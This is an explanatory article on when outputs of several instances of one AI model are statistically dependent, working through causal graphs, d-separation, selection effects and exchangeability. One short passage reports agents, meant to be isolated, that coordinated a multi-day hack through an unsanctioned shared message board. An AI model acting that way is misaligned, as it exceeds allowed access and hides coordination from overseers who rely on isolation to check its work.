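# Statistical dependence among the outputs of several instances of one AI model

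## What does it mean for the outputs of two instances to be dependent?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A company trains it once and then runs many copies at the same time. Thousands of people may each be talking to a copy, and one customer may have a dozen copies working on parts of a single job or checking each other's answers. Each running copy is an instance of the model, with its own context and output.

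The outputs of two instances are statistically dependent if learning one output changes the probabilities we should assign to the other. This matters when counting answers, because five instances that approve the same code may provide as much evidence as five independent checks or little more than one, depending on what the instances had in common.

### How an instance produces an output

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. The prompt is everything an instance receives before it answers, including the question and any standing instructions, earlier messages and attached documents. Both input and output text are divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the weights and the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A separate routine, the sampler, uses random numbers to pick one token according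 to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The network then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and this repeats until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end.

So chance enters only at the sampler. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, write the process as a causal model, following the earlier *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). One function turns the model and the text so far into a distribution over tokens, and a second function turns that distribution and a noise value into a token. Once someone has fixed the model, the prompt and all the noise values, the output follows exactly. That allows the whole loop to fold into one equation for instance i:

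Y_i = f(W, X_i, U_i)

Here Y_i is the output, W the weights, X_i the prompt and U_i the random numbers. W has no subscript because every instance runs on the same weights. For example, suppose the network answers a yes-or-no question and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The sampler draws a number U evenly between 0 and 1, and the output is "yes" if U falls below 0.9.

### The causal graph

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it influences. In this graph, training has an arrow to W. A shared task, such as several instances reviewing the same contract, has an arrow to each of the prompts X_1, X_2 and so on. A seed is a number from which a computer generates a fixed sequence of random numbers, and the source of the seeds has an arrow to each U_i. W has an arrow to every output, while each X_i and U_i has an arrow only to the Y_i with the same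 index.

No arrow runs from one output to another, so any dependence between Y_1 and Y_2 has to come from something upstream of both. (If one instance reads what another wrote, the graph needs an extra arrow from Y_1 to X_2, and the first output is then a cause of the second.) This reasoning applies an old idea that if two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the formal version that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach published in 1956. In this version, a common cause C "screens off" the correlation between A and B, which means that A and B are uncorrelated among the cases where C is present and also among the cases where C is absent. For larger graphs, a mechanical rule called d-separation identifies which variables screen off a correlation.

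### Two prompts, two instances

Suppose a model answers yes to one prompt with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. A fair coin toss picks one of the prompts, and two instances of the model both receive it. Each instance samples its answer using its own random numbers.

On the first prompt both answer yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and on the second with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.41. Doing the same for the other combinations gives the joint distribution of the two outputs, which is just the list of probabilities for every pair of values they can take:

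| | Second instance: yes | Second instance: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First instance: yes | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First instance: no | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Two outputs are independent if every entry in this table is the product of the separate probabilities of the two answers. Each instance answers yes half the time overall, so every cell would be 0.25 if the outputs were independent. Not every cell is 0.25, so the outputs are dependent.

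Covariance, correlation and mutual information are three ways to measure the gap. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, E[Y_1 Y_2] − E[Y_1] E[Y_2], which here is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The correlation divides the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Each standard deviation is 0.5, so the correlation is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. Mutual information measures how much knowing one output reduces uncertainty about the other on average, in bits. Here it is about 0.32 bits, where a full bit would mean that one answer determines the other.

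Two outputs are conditionally independent when the same product rule holds within each value of some third variable, such as the prompt. Given the first prompt, the probability of two yeses is 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9, and the rule also holds given the second prompt. The correlation given the prompt is therefore zero, and someone who already knows the prompt learns nothing about the second answer from the first. Someone who sees the first instance answer yes without knowing the prompt should think it 90% likely that the coin picked the first prompt, and should expect a yes from the second instance with probability 0.82 instead of 0.5.

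The covariance is 0.16 because, with separate random numbers, it equals the variance of the yes-probability across prompts. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 each lie 0.4 from their mean, and 0.4² = 0.16. If they were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the correlation would drop from 0.64 to 0.04. If they were both 0.5, it would be zero, even though the instances still shared a prompt. A shared cause only makes dependence possible, and the amount of dependence depends on how much the output probabilities change when the cause changes.

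Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, looked for this pattern in real systems. They had eight classifiers built from language models label each of 20 prompts as safe or unsafe 100 times. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a collection of user requests and model responses. Pooled over all the prompts, the answers of two classifiers correlated at up to 0.69. Within a prompt, the average correlations lay between −0.10 and 0.15. The classifiers were different models or configurations, so this is not a direct test on copies of one model, but their reason for expecting independence, that every query uses fresh randomness, applies equally to copies. With 100 calls, a correlation of 0.1 on a single prompt is ordinary sampling error, and they could have missed a real dependence much smaller than that.

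Zero correlation is equivalent to independence for yes-or-no outputs, but not in general. If Y_1 is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y_2 is its square, the correlation is zero although Y_1 determines Y_2. Outputs can also be independent pair by pair without being independent as a group. Suppose two instances answer yes or no by fair coin tosses, and a third reads both answers and says yes exactly when they match. Any two of the three outputs are independent, yet any two of them determine the third. For this reason, Khalaf and colleagues also tested all eight answers jointly, and only one of the 20 prompts failed at the 5% level, as expected by chance.

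### Agreement without dependence

Two instances can agree often even when their outputs are independent. Suppose each answers yes 95% of the time, independently of the other. They both say yes with probability 0.9025 and both say no with probability 0.0025, so they agree 90.5% of the time, even though knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, ran into this problem when they asked whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. Two observers who are right with probabilities p and q, and whose errors are unrelated, still match (both right or both wrong) with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Geirhos and colleagues subtract this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the most that the difference could be, which gives a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

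κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a later comparison of vision models with people, shows that this kappa is a rescaled covariance, with twice the covariance in the numerator. The same algebra works for yes-or-no answers. In the two-prompt example, the instances agree 82% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, so κ = 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64, which equals the correlation because both instances say yes equally often. For the instances that say yes 95% of the time, an observed agreement of 92% would seem high but give a kappa of only about 0.16.

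Dependence without agreement is possible too. Let a coin decide which of two instances argues for a motion and which argues against it, and let each then vote for its own side. They never agree, and their correlation is −1. At the other end, a model that answers yes to everything produces perfect agreement and no dependence at all, since there was never anything to learn from the first answer. (The correlation is undefined in that case, because the outputs have no variance.)

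### Dependent relative to what?

Dependence is a property of a distribution, not of two particular answers. To say whether two outputs are dependent, one must therefore specify which of the prompts, weights, and random numbers could have been different. The two-prompt example gives quite different results when only this specification changes.

| What varies | Both say yes | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
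| One coin toss picks the prompt for both; separate random numbers | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| A separate coin toss picks each instance's prompt; separate random numbers | 0.25 | 0 |
| First prompt fixed; separate random numbers | 0.81 | 0 |
| First prompt fixed; both instances use the same U | 0.90 | 1 |
| Prompt fixed; training could have produced either of two sets of weights, with yes-probability 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

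In the second row, the instances have identical weights and their outputs are still independent, so sharing weights does not by itself create dependence when the weights are fixed. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports a similar result from measurements within single models. Answers to different questions showed detectable joint structure only when they shared a seed or a piece of prompt.

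In the fourth row, the random numbers have a common source. Each instance still outputs yes 90% of the time, as in the third row, but now whenever one outputs yes, they all do. Corvelo Benz and colleagues feed different models the same noise to compare them with fewer samples, and they likewise note that this changes the joint distribution but not each model's own distribution.

The last row is the same as the first, but with weights in place of prompts. Here, someone doesn't know which of two models is running, so one instance's answer is evidence about the weights and therefore about the next answer. The third row describes a user who holds one particular model fixed.

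"Holding the prompt fixed" also has to mean holding the whole prompt fixed, including any reasoning text the runs continue. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason in text about a case, such as whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. They sampled several stretches of reasoning for each case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch. For a given case, typically about half of the variance in the reported probabilities was between stretches of reasoning. Two runs that continue the same reasoning are therefore correlated at about 0.5 given the case. Given both the case and the reasoning text, only the fresh random numbers vary between runs.

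### Senses of "the same AI"

People often say that several runs of a model are, or aren't, "the same AI", but they can be referring to different parts of the graph. The post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* gives the example of a debate in which two AI debaters argue before an AI judge. One can call the three different AIs because training rewards them differently, call the two debaters the same AI because their prompts are similar, or call all three the same AI because they started from the same weights.

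If two instances have the same weights, the graph has a single W with arrows to both outputs. If developers fine-tuned two models differently from one pretrained model, the models share only their pretraining (the long first phase of training, on a huge body of text). The graph then needs two points, W_1 and W_2, with the pretraining run as a common cause of both. Sharing weights or pretraining doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Kulveit (2025) points out in *The Pando Problem* that one set of weights can support both a polite, helpful character and a sneaky one, depending on the prompt. In the equation, changing the prompt changes X_i.

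Shared context concerns the prompts: X_1 and X_2 contain some of the same text. The post lists shared activations separately, meaning the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it reads. In a standard model without hardware noise, two runs share these when they have the same weights and their prompts begin with the same text. Since weights and text determine the activations, anyone who holds W and both prompts fixed has held the activations fixed too. (Real hardware can make the activations differ slightly from run to run, and the equation needs a further noise term to cover that.)

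Shared memory is a store of notes that several instances can consult. If the instances only read from it, it is one more common cause of their prompts. If they also write to it, one instance's output can affect another's prompt through the store, so common causes are no longer the only connection between the outputs. The post's remaining senses, a shared reward and a shared role in training, are part of the history of W. After training has ended, they can affect the outputs only through the weights it produced.

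The word "instance" has a loose and a strict use. Smolin and Wilder define an instance as a model plus the text in its context, so two runs on identical text would count as one. Hao and Ho (2026), who trained models to identify with different things in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, define it as one running process, so a second process on the same context is a different individual. Counting answers requires the second, strict definition, because two runs with the same W and the same X still have their own U_1 and U_2 and can give different answers.

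## Which variables must be held fixed for the outputs to become independent?

Holding a variable fixed means comparing only cases in which it has the same value, which amounts to knowing its value. In the two-prompt example, knowing the prompt made the answers independent, but only because the weights were already fixed and each instance had its own random numbers. In general, which variables must be fixed depends on the arrows in the causal graph.

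Judea Pearl introduced d-separation as a rule for working out which variables to hold fixed from the arrows alone. The UCLA Causality Blog's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) explains that the idea is to associate dependence with connectedness. Two variables can be dependent only if an open path joins them. A path can follow arrows in either direction, and fixing the right variables blocks it.

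### Chains, forks and colliders

A variable in the middle of a path sits in one of three arrangements:

- In a chain, A → B → C, the middle variable passes on the influence of the first. The path from task to prompt to output is a chain. Fixing the prompt blocks it, because the task affects the output only through the text that the instance reads.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause, as in Y_1 ← W → Y_2. Fixing it blocks the path.
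- In a collider, A → B ← C, both arrows point into the middle variable, as in X_1 → Y_1 ← W. This path is blocked to begin with, and fixing B, or anything downstream of B, opens it.

Colliders behave in the opposite way from the others because two unrelated causes become related once we know their common effect. Suppose one fair coin flip determines whether the weights are lenient or strict, and another determines whether the question is easy or hard. The output is yes unless the weights are strict and the question is hard. The two flips are independent, but someone who sees a yes and learns that the weights are strict can conclude that the question was easy.

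*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013; first published in 1989) combines these cases into one definition. If L is the set of variables held fixed, a path is open given L when every collider on it is in L or has a descendant in L, and every other variable between its ends is outside L. Any other path is blocked. L d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

### What the rule guarantees

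The rule rests on a factorisation. If the arrows never form a loop, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable given its parents (the variables with arrows into it). Write t for the shared task and average over the random numbers, assuming each instance has its own. For two instances the product is

P(t, w, x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2) = P(t) P(w) P(x_1 | t) P(x_2 | t) P(y_1 | w, x_1) P(y_2 | w, x_2)

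The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that this is equivalent to the local Markov condition: given its parents, a variable is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it. The parents of Y_1 are now W and X_1, and Y_2 isn't downstream of Y_1. So the weights and the first prompt should be enough to separate the outputs. The formula confirms it:

P(y_1, y_2 | w, x_1) = P(y_1 | w, x_1) × Σ P(x_2 | x_1) P(y_2 | w, x_2), summing over x_2

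The first factor contains only y_1 and the second only y_2, which is the product rule for independence.

Verma and Pearl (2013) proved in *Causal Networks*, first published in 1988, that this works for every graph without loops. Their proof adds variables one at a time, with causes before effects, and uses four general properties of conditional independence (for example, if A is independent of B, then B is independent of A). The result requires the graph to be correct but doesn't depend on the form of the functions, so it covers long texts as well as yes-or-no answers, and it holds even if nobody understands what the network does with its prompt.

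Geiger and colleagues state a weaker converse, that if L leaves a path open, at least one distribution that fits the graph makes the two variables dependent. Under other distributions that fit the graph, the variables can still be independent. In the two-prompt example with yes-probabilities p and q, the covariance is ((p − q)/2)², which is zero exactly when p = q, even though the path through the shared prompt is still open.

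Meek (2013), in the 1995 paper *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, showed how exceptional such cases are for variables with finitely many values. An independence that the arrows don't imply holds only if the probabilities satisfy some polynomial equation, such as p = q. The pairs (p, q) that satisfy this equation form a diagonal line in the square of all possible pairs. The line has no area, so someone who drew p and q from any smooth distribution would have probability zero of hitting it. In this sense, connection implies dependence for almost all parameter values. Geiger and Pearl (1988), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, had already shown that every such graph has some distribution with exactly the independences that the graph displays, but Meek points out that they used normal distributions, which don't cover discrete variables such as tokens.

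"Almost all" is less reassuring than it sounds for a trained model, because the model's probabilities are not drawn at random. If a model is trained to refuse a whole class of requests, its probability of refusing may be very close to 1 on every prompt in the class. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) lists cancelling paths, deterministic variables and deterministic relations as ways extra independences can arise.

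The effects of a shared prompt and linked random numbers can cancel. Suppose a fair coin picks one of two prompts for both instances, and each instance answers yes with probability 0.75 on the first prompt and 0.25 on the second. The first instance answers yes when U, a uniform random number between 0 and 1, is below that probability, and the second instance uses 1 − U instead. On the first prompt, both answer yes if U lies between 0.25 and 0.75, which has probability 0.5. On the second prompt, they never both answer yes. The average is 0.25, the same as for two independent fair answers. The mirrored random numbers reduce agreement by as much as the shared prompt increases it, so neither effect is visible in the answers.

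Cases of near-independence matter more in practice, and Meek suggests that the interesting problems with real data involve them. With p = 0.51 and q = 0.49, the correlation is 0.0004, and distinguishing it from zero would take roughly 25 million pairs of answers. Failing to find dependence is therefore poor evidence that no path is open.

### The paths between two outputs

Now put the random numbers back into the graph and let them have a common source, the seed. If neither instance reads the other's output, there are just three paths between Y_1 and Y_2:

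- Y_1 ← W → Y_2
- Y_1 ← X_1 ← task → X_2 → Y_2
- Y_1 ← U_1 ← seed → U_2 → Y_2

None of these paths contains a collider, so fixing any one variable on a path blocks it, and fixing more variables from this list doesn't reopen it. To make the outputs independent, we need to fix at least one variable on each path. If the instances draw their random numbers separately, the third path doesn't exist.

| Held fixed | Separate random numbers | Shared seed |
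| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Open through the weights and the task | Open through the weights, the task and the seed |
| Weights | Open through the task | Open through the task and the seed |
| Both prompts | Open through the weights | Open through the weights and the seed |
| Weights and either prompt | Independent | Open through the seed |
| Weights and task | Independent | Open through the seed |
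| Weights, either prompt and the seed | Independent | Independent |

If the weights are fixed, fixing the prompt of just one of two instances is enough to make their outputs independent. Suppose a coin flip selects one of two tasks. Under the first task, each instance separately receives prompt A with probability 0.8 and prompt B otherwise. Under the second, these probabilities are swapped. The model answers yes to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1. Before we see any output, the probability that the second instance answers yes is 0.5. A yes from the first instance raises this to about 0.615, because it suggests that the first instance received A, which makes the first task more likely. If we already know the first instance's prompt, its answer gives no further evidence about the task, so it doesn't change the probability for the second instance.

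Now suppose we know that the first instance received prompt A. The probability of a yes from the second is then 0.644, whether the first answered yes or no. The first answer depends on the task only through the first prompt, so once we know that prompt, the answer gives us no more information about the task. We still don't know which prompt the second instance received, but the first answer doesn't help us work that out.

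The prompts alone are not enough if the weights vary, because the first answer is then evidence about which model is running. (If one particular set of weights is in use throughout, W is already fixed; whether it then still counts as a cause is a separate question.)

Fixing the task works only if "task" covers everything the two prompts have in common. Fixing only the job name recorded in a log isn't enough, because two prompts for the same job might also quote the same mistaken document, which would form a second path. Fixing each instance's complete prompt is safer because the prompt contains everything the instance read. This blocks every path that enters through the prompt, including any that nobody thought to draw.

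The weights can also influence the prompts. In a long conversation, each prompt includes the model's own earlier replies, which adds an arrow from W to each X_i. This opens new paths such as Y_1 ← X_1 ← W → Y_2, but each one has an arrow pointing out of W, so fixing W blocks it. Fixing the weights and either complete prompt is still enough to make the outputs independent.

With three instances on one task, fixing the weights W and the first prompt X_1 separates the first output from the other two, but those two remain connected through the task. To make all n outputs independent, one must fix the weights and either the task or n − 1 of the prompts. The outputs are then jointly independent, not just pairwise independent, because their joint probability becomes a product of n separate factors. In larger systems, where instances share files in complicated ways, listing paths by hand is impractical.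 Geiger and colleagues give a search that finds every variable a chosen set separates from a given variable, in time proportional to the number of arrows.

A shared seed is easy to miss because causal graphs often leave out the noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual practice of drawing only the main variables, each with an error term that is not drawn. Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that the Markov condition holds for such a graph if the error terms are independent. Two instances with the same seed violate that assumption. Suppose the weights and both prompts are fixed, the yes-probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and both instances use the same random draw U. Both answer yes whenever U is below 0.5, which has probability 0.5, whereas independent answers would both be yes with probability 0.45. The correlation between the answers is 0.33, even though all the causes drawn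 in the graph are fixed.

### When one instance reads another's output

Suppose the first instance writes a draft and the second receives it for review. This adds the arrow Y_1 → X_2 to the graph, and with it the path Y_1 → X_2 → Y_2. Fixing the weights and either the *first* prompt or the task no longer makes the outputs independent, because none of these variables lies on the new path. Fixing the weights and the complete *second* prompt still does (assuming separate random numbers), because every path into Y_2 goes through W or X_2. The prompt to fix is therefore the receiver's, whereas either prompt would do without the new arrow.

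If the second prompt quotes the whole draft, fixing that prompt also fixes the draft, so the independence is trivial because Y_1 can no longer vary. The result is more informative if the second instance receives only a summary, because many drafts could have produced the same summary. Given the weights and the prompt that contains the summary, the review does not depend on which of those drafts the first instance wrote.

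Outputs can remain dependent when only part of each prompt is held fixed. Suppose the first instance answers yes half the time, and the second sees both the question and the first answer. The second answers yes with probability 0.9 after reading a yes and 0.1 after reading a no. An observer whose log contains the question but not the quoted answer will find that both instances answer yes 45% of the time and that their answers have a correlation of 0.8. The observer may wrongly conclude that two runs on identical prompts are dependent, when the second prompt also contained the first answer.

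The same reasoning covers exchanges with several rounds if each round's prompts and outputs are separate variables. For example, two debaters might write opening statements, read each other's, and then write replies at the same time. The first debater's second-round prompt contains both opening statements. Given the weights and that prompt, its reply is independent of the second debater's reply, because it doesn't affect what the second debater writes. If the second debater could read the first's reply before writing its own, there would be another arrow from that reply to the second debater's prompt, and the second debater's prompt would be the one to hold fixed.

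Instances can exchange information even when their designers gave them no channel for it, so their isolation needs to be checked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that coordinated a multi-day hack through an unsanctioned shared message board.

### Selecting outputs can make them dependent

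Fixing more variables did no harm in the cases so far, but fixing an effect of the outputs can make independent outputs dependent. Suppose two instances each answer yes or no with equal probability, using separate random numbers with everything else fixed, so their answers are independent. An evaluator keeps the pair only if at least one answer is yes. This removes no–no from the four equally likely combinations and leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each.

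Among the pairs that remain, each instance answers yes with probability 2/3, and both answer yes with probability 1/3. The covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9 and each answer has variance 2/9, so the correlation is −0.5. If the first instance answers no, the second always answers yes.

In the graph, the evaluator's decision K is a collider (Y_1 → K ← Y_2), and looking only at surviving pairs fixes it. Fixing the weights and both prompts as well doesn't remove the resulting dependence, because none of them lies on this path. Fixing any variable downstream of K has a similar effect to fixing K. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a graph in which two variables are independent given a common cause, but become dependent once we also learn the value of a later consequence of both.

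The effect grows with the share of pairs the evaluator discards. If each instance answers yes with probability p, the same filter produces a correlation of −(1 − p). For p = 0.9 the correlation is −0.1, because the filter discards few pairs. For p = 0.1 it is −0.9. So a filter that keeps only problems on which at least one attempt succeeded distorts the results most for hard problems.

A different filter can produce a positive correlation. If the evaluator keeps only pairs that match, the remaining answers have correlation 1, even if they were independent before filtering. Similarly, if people post screenshots only when two instances give the same odd answer, those screenshots are weak evidence of how often instances agree.

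Best-of-n selection is a common case. A program samples n outputs for one prompt, a scoring model rates each, and the program returns the output with the highest score. Suppose n is 2, a yes means a correct answer, and the scoring model always rates a correct answer higher than a wrong one. An analyst who studies only the problems for which the program returned a correct answer is then applying the filter above. Knowing which output scored higher also creates dependence. If the two scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, they have a correlation of 0.5 among the cases in which the first output scores higher, because the second score has to be below the first.

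The answers returned by two separate best-of-n runs are independent given the generating model's weights, the prompts and the scoring model, provided the runs use separate random numbers, because each answer depends only on its own run's candidates. The scoring model must be held fixed because it influences both choices. Filtering each output by a fixed test of its own, such as whether it is valid code, also preserves independence, since each decision depends on only one output. If the program instead keeps the best tenth of all outputs, every output helps set the cutoff for the others, so the selection is a collider that links them.

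### Outputs at temperature zero

Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours the most probable tokens. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token. If we ignore hardware noise, the output then doesn't depend on the random numbers, so the equation becomes Y_i = f(W, X_i) and a shared seed has no effect.

Setting the temperature to zero raises the correlation across prompts in the original two-prompt example from 0.64 to 1, because the model then always answers yes to the first prompt and no to the second. Given the weights and the prompt, however, each output is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. A second run on the same prompt is therefore conditionally independent of the first, but it can't serve as a check because it can only repeat the first answer.

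Ordinary d-separation misses some of the independences that determinism creates. If the second instance reads the first output, the path Y_1 → X_2 → Y_2 stays open even when the weights W and the first prompt X_1 are fixed, so d-separation doesn't show that the outputs are independent. But at temperature zero, W and X_1 determine Y_1, so Y_1 can't carry any further information about Y_2. Verma and Pearl mentioned an extended rule under which a path is also blocked if the fixed variables determine a variable on it.

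This amended criterion is now called D-separation, with a capital D, after a 1990 paper by Geiger, Verma and Pearl. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, proves that it can be applied in two steps. The first step enlarges the set of fixed variables by adding every deterministic variable whose parents are all in the set, repeating until none are left to add. The second step applies ordinary d-separation with the enlarged set, counting a path as blocked if one of its end points is in the set. In the review example, the starting set {W, X_1} grows to {W, X_1, Y_1}, and every path in question is blocked because Y_1 is one of its end points.

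The same procedure works at higher temperatures if the graph includes the random numbers. W, X_1 and U_1 determine Y_1, so fixing all three makes the outputs independent even if the instances share a seed and the second reads the first's output. Fixing them also removes the selection effect, because a fixed output can't be correlated with anything, whatever filter the evaluator applies.

*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013), which dates from 1991, gives a test that changes the graph instead of the set of fixed variables. For each unfixed deterministic variable, the test replaces the arrows leaving that variable with arrows from its parents. In the review example, W → X_2 and X_1 → X_2 replace Y_1 → X_2. The first output, Y_1, then has no outgoing arrows, and the graph shows that fixing W and X_1 separates it from the other variables.

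Without the exception for fixed variables, the test can miss an independence. Suppose a template combines a task and a date into one prompt, which both instances read. Fixing that prompt and the weights separates the outputs. But if we replaced the prompt's outgoing arrows with arrows from the task and the date, the prompt would no longer lie between them and the outputs, so fixing it and the weights would no longer separate the outputs.

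D-separation still uses only the arrows and the knowledge of which variables are deterministic. It therefore misses cases such as a model that answers yes to every prompt, whose outputs are independent with nothing held fixed. If hardware noise can change which token has the highest probability, the weights and the prompt no longer determine the output, even at temperature zero. The ordinary criterion then applies, provided the noise is separate for each run. When a reviewer reads the first output, this criterion requires holding fixed the weights and the reviewer's complete prompt.

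## If the weights never change, can they be a common cause?

After training, a model's weights are fixed, so outputs generated from a fixed prompt with separate random numbers are independent. But suppose someone who has never used the model sees one instance approve a piece of code. She now has some reason to expect a second instance to approve it too, because both use the same weights, even though those weights never change.

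Both descriptions are right, because they use different probabilities. If the model approves the code with probability 0.7, an engineer who runs 10,000 pairs of instances will find that both approve in about 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7) and that the correlation is close to zero. The newcomer doesn't know the model's approval probability, so her probabilities for her first pair average over all the values it might have. If she ran one pair on each of many different models and pooled the results, she would find a correlation.

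### Exchangeable outputs

The newcomer has no reason to treat the first instance differently from the fifth, so she gives yes–yes–no the same probability as no–yes–yes or any other reordering. Outputs are called exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws with the same probability of yes are always exchangeable, but exchangeable outputs can be dependent.

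Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, give an example with two urns that hold different proportions of black balls. A fair coin flip determines which urn is used, out of the observer's sight, and someone then draws balls from it, putting each one back. The order of the draws doesn't affect their joint probability, but each ball is evidence about the urn and therefore about the next ball. The same is true if two possible sets of weights replace the urns.

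The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence works like this. His theorem, in its version for yes-or-no outputs, states that an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if there is a random variable θ, between 0 and 1, such that given θ the outputs are independent and each is yes with probability θ. A particular run of n outputs with k yeses then has probability

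P(y_1, …, y_n) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dμ(θ)

where μ is the distribution of θ. The share of yeses settles down to θ as the sequence gets longer.

When instances of one model answer the same yes-or-no prompt, θ is the probability of a yes that the weights assign to that prompt. An engineer who knows θ treats the outputs as independent, while a newcomer who doesn't know it averages over its possible values and therefore treats them as dependent. Brogueira and Figueiredo say that the draws are dependent because the parameter is unknown, and that its existence alone isn't enough to make them so.

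Adding a second layer of hidden variables, with a fresh one drawn independently for each output, does not affect whether the outputs are independent. Suppose each instance separately receives an easy or a hard question, with equal probability. A lenient model says yes to an easy question with probability 0.9 and to a hard one with probability 0.7. For a strict model, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. If we know which model is running, the outputs are independent, whether or not we see the questions. If the two models are equally likely and we see neither the model nor the questions, the correlation between any two outputs is 0.36.

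### Why the sequence has to be infinite

The theorem fails for some finite sequences. One example is the two debaters who always vote for opposite sides of a motion, with a coin deciding who gets which side. Their votes are exchangeable, since yes–no and no–yes are equally likely, but the correlation is −1. No distribution of θ can produce this, because votes that are independent given θ would sometimes match if θ is strictly between 0 and 1, and would always match if θ is 0 or 1.

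If a third debater were added, the three could not all disagree with one another, because at least two of any three yes-or-no votes must be equal. This is a special case of a general limit on negative correlation. If n exchangeable outputs each have variance v and every pair has covariance c, the variance of their total is nv + n(n − 1)c. A variance can't be negative, so the correlation c/v is at least −1/(n − 1). The lowest possible correlation is therefore −1 for two outputs, −1/2 for three and −1/9 for ten. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the correlation can't be negative.

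De Finetti's formula gives the same result directly. The probability that two outputs are both yes is the average of θ², and the probability that each is yes is the average of θ, so

Cov(Y_1, Y_2) = E[θ²] − E[θ]² = Var(θ)

which is never below zero.

The condition requires only that the observer would treat any number of further runs in the same way as the ones she has seen, not that anyone actually run infinitely many instances. A service that will always supply another answer to the same prompt, with fresh random numbers, meets this condition. A program that hands out a fixed set of roles doesn't, and neither does a filter. For example, suppose two instances each answer yes or no independently and with equal probability, and an evaluator discards every pair with two noes. The answers in the remaining pairs have a correlation of −0.5. These pairs have the same distribution as two members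 of a trio in which one instance, chosen at random, says no and the other two say yes. By the limit above, a group of four could not have this correlation between every two members.

The rule against negative correlation also applies only to outputs that the observer regards as interchangeable. Suppose one model approves contract A with probability 0.9 and contract B with probability 0.1, and another model does the reverse. An observer who thinks the two models equally likely, and sees one instance approve A, should lower her probability that another instance approves B from 0.5 to 0.18. The correlation between the two approvals is −0.64. Answers about the same contract are exchangeable, but swapping an answer about A with one about B changes the joint distribution. Statisticians call such answers partially exchangeable. Uncertainty about the weights can therefore make outputs on different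 prompts positively or negatively correlated, but it can't make runs on the same prompt negatively correlated.

### How outputs replace knowledge of the weights

Suppose the newcomer considers every yes-probability θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Before she sees any outputs, the probability of a yes is the average of θ, which is 1/2. The probability of two yeses is the average of θ², which is 1/3. After one yes, the probability of another is therefore (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The covariance between two outputs is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and each output has variance 1/4, so the correlation is 1/3.

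Now let her see n outputs, of which k are yes. The next is yes with probability

m = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If the next output is indeed yes, both counts go up by one and the probability for the one after it becomes (k + 2)/(n + 3). The difference between the two fractions simplifies to (1 − m)/(n + 3). The covariance of the next two outputs is m times this difference, and each has variance m(1 − m). Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves a correlation of 1/(n + 3), whatever the value of k.

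| Outputs seen, all yes | Probability that the next is yes | Correlation of the next two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

After enough outputs, the newcomer knows the yes-probability almost as well as the engineer does, so one more answer hardly changes what she expects from the next. She still doesn't know the weights, which fix a yes-probability for every possible prompt. A thousand answers to one prompt let her estimate only one of these probabilities, and they help her predict answers to another prompt only to the extent that she thinks the two probabilities are related.

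The steady decline depends on the uniform starting point. If she begins with two equally likely values for θ, 0.9 and 0.1, the correlation starts at 0.64, falls to 0.39 after one yes and reaches 0.08 after two. A yes followed by a no brings it back to 0.64, since the two outputs cancel as evidence. If she starts nearly certain that θ is close to 0.5, the correlation is small from the beginning.

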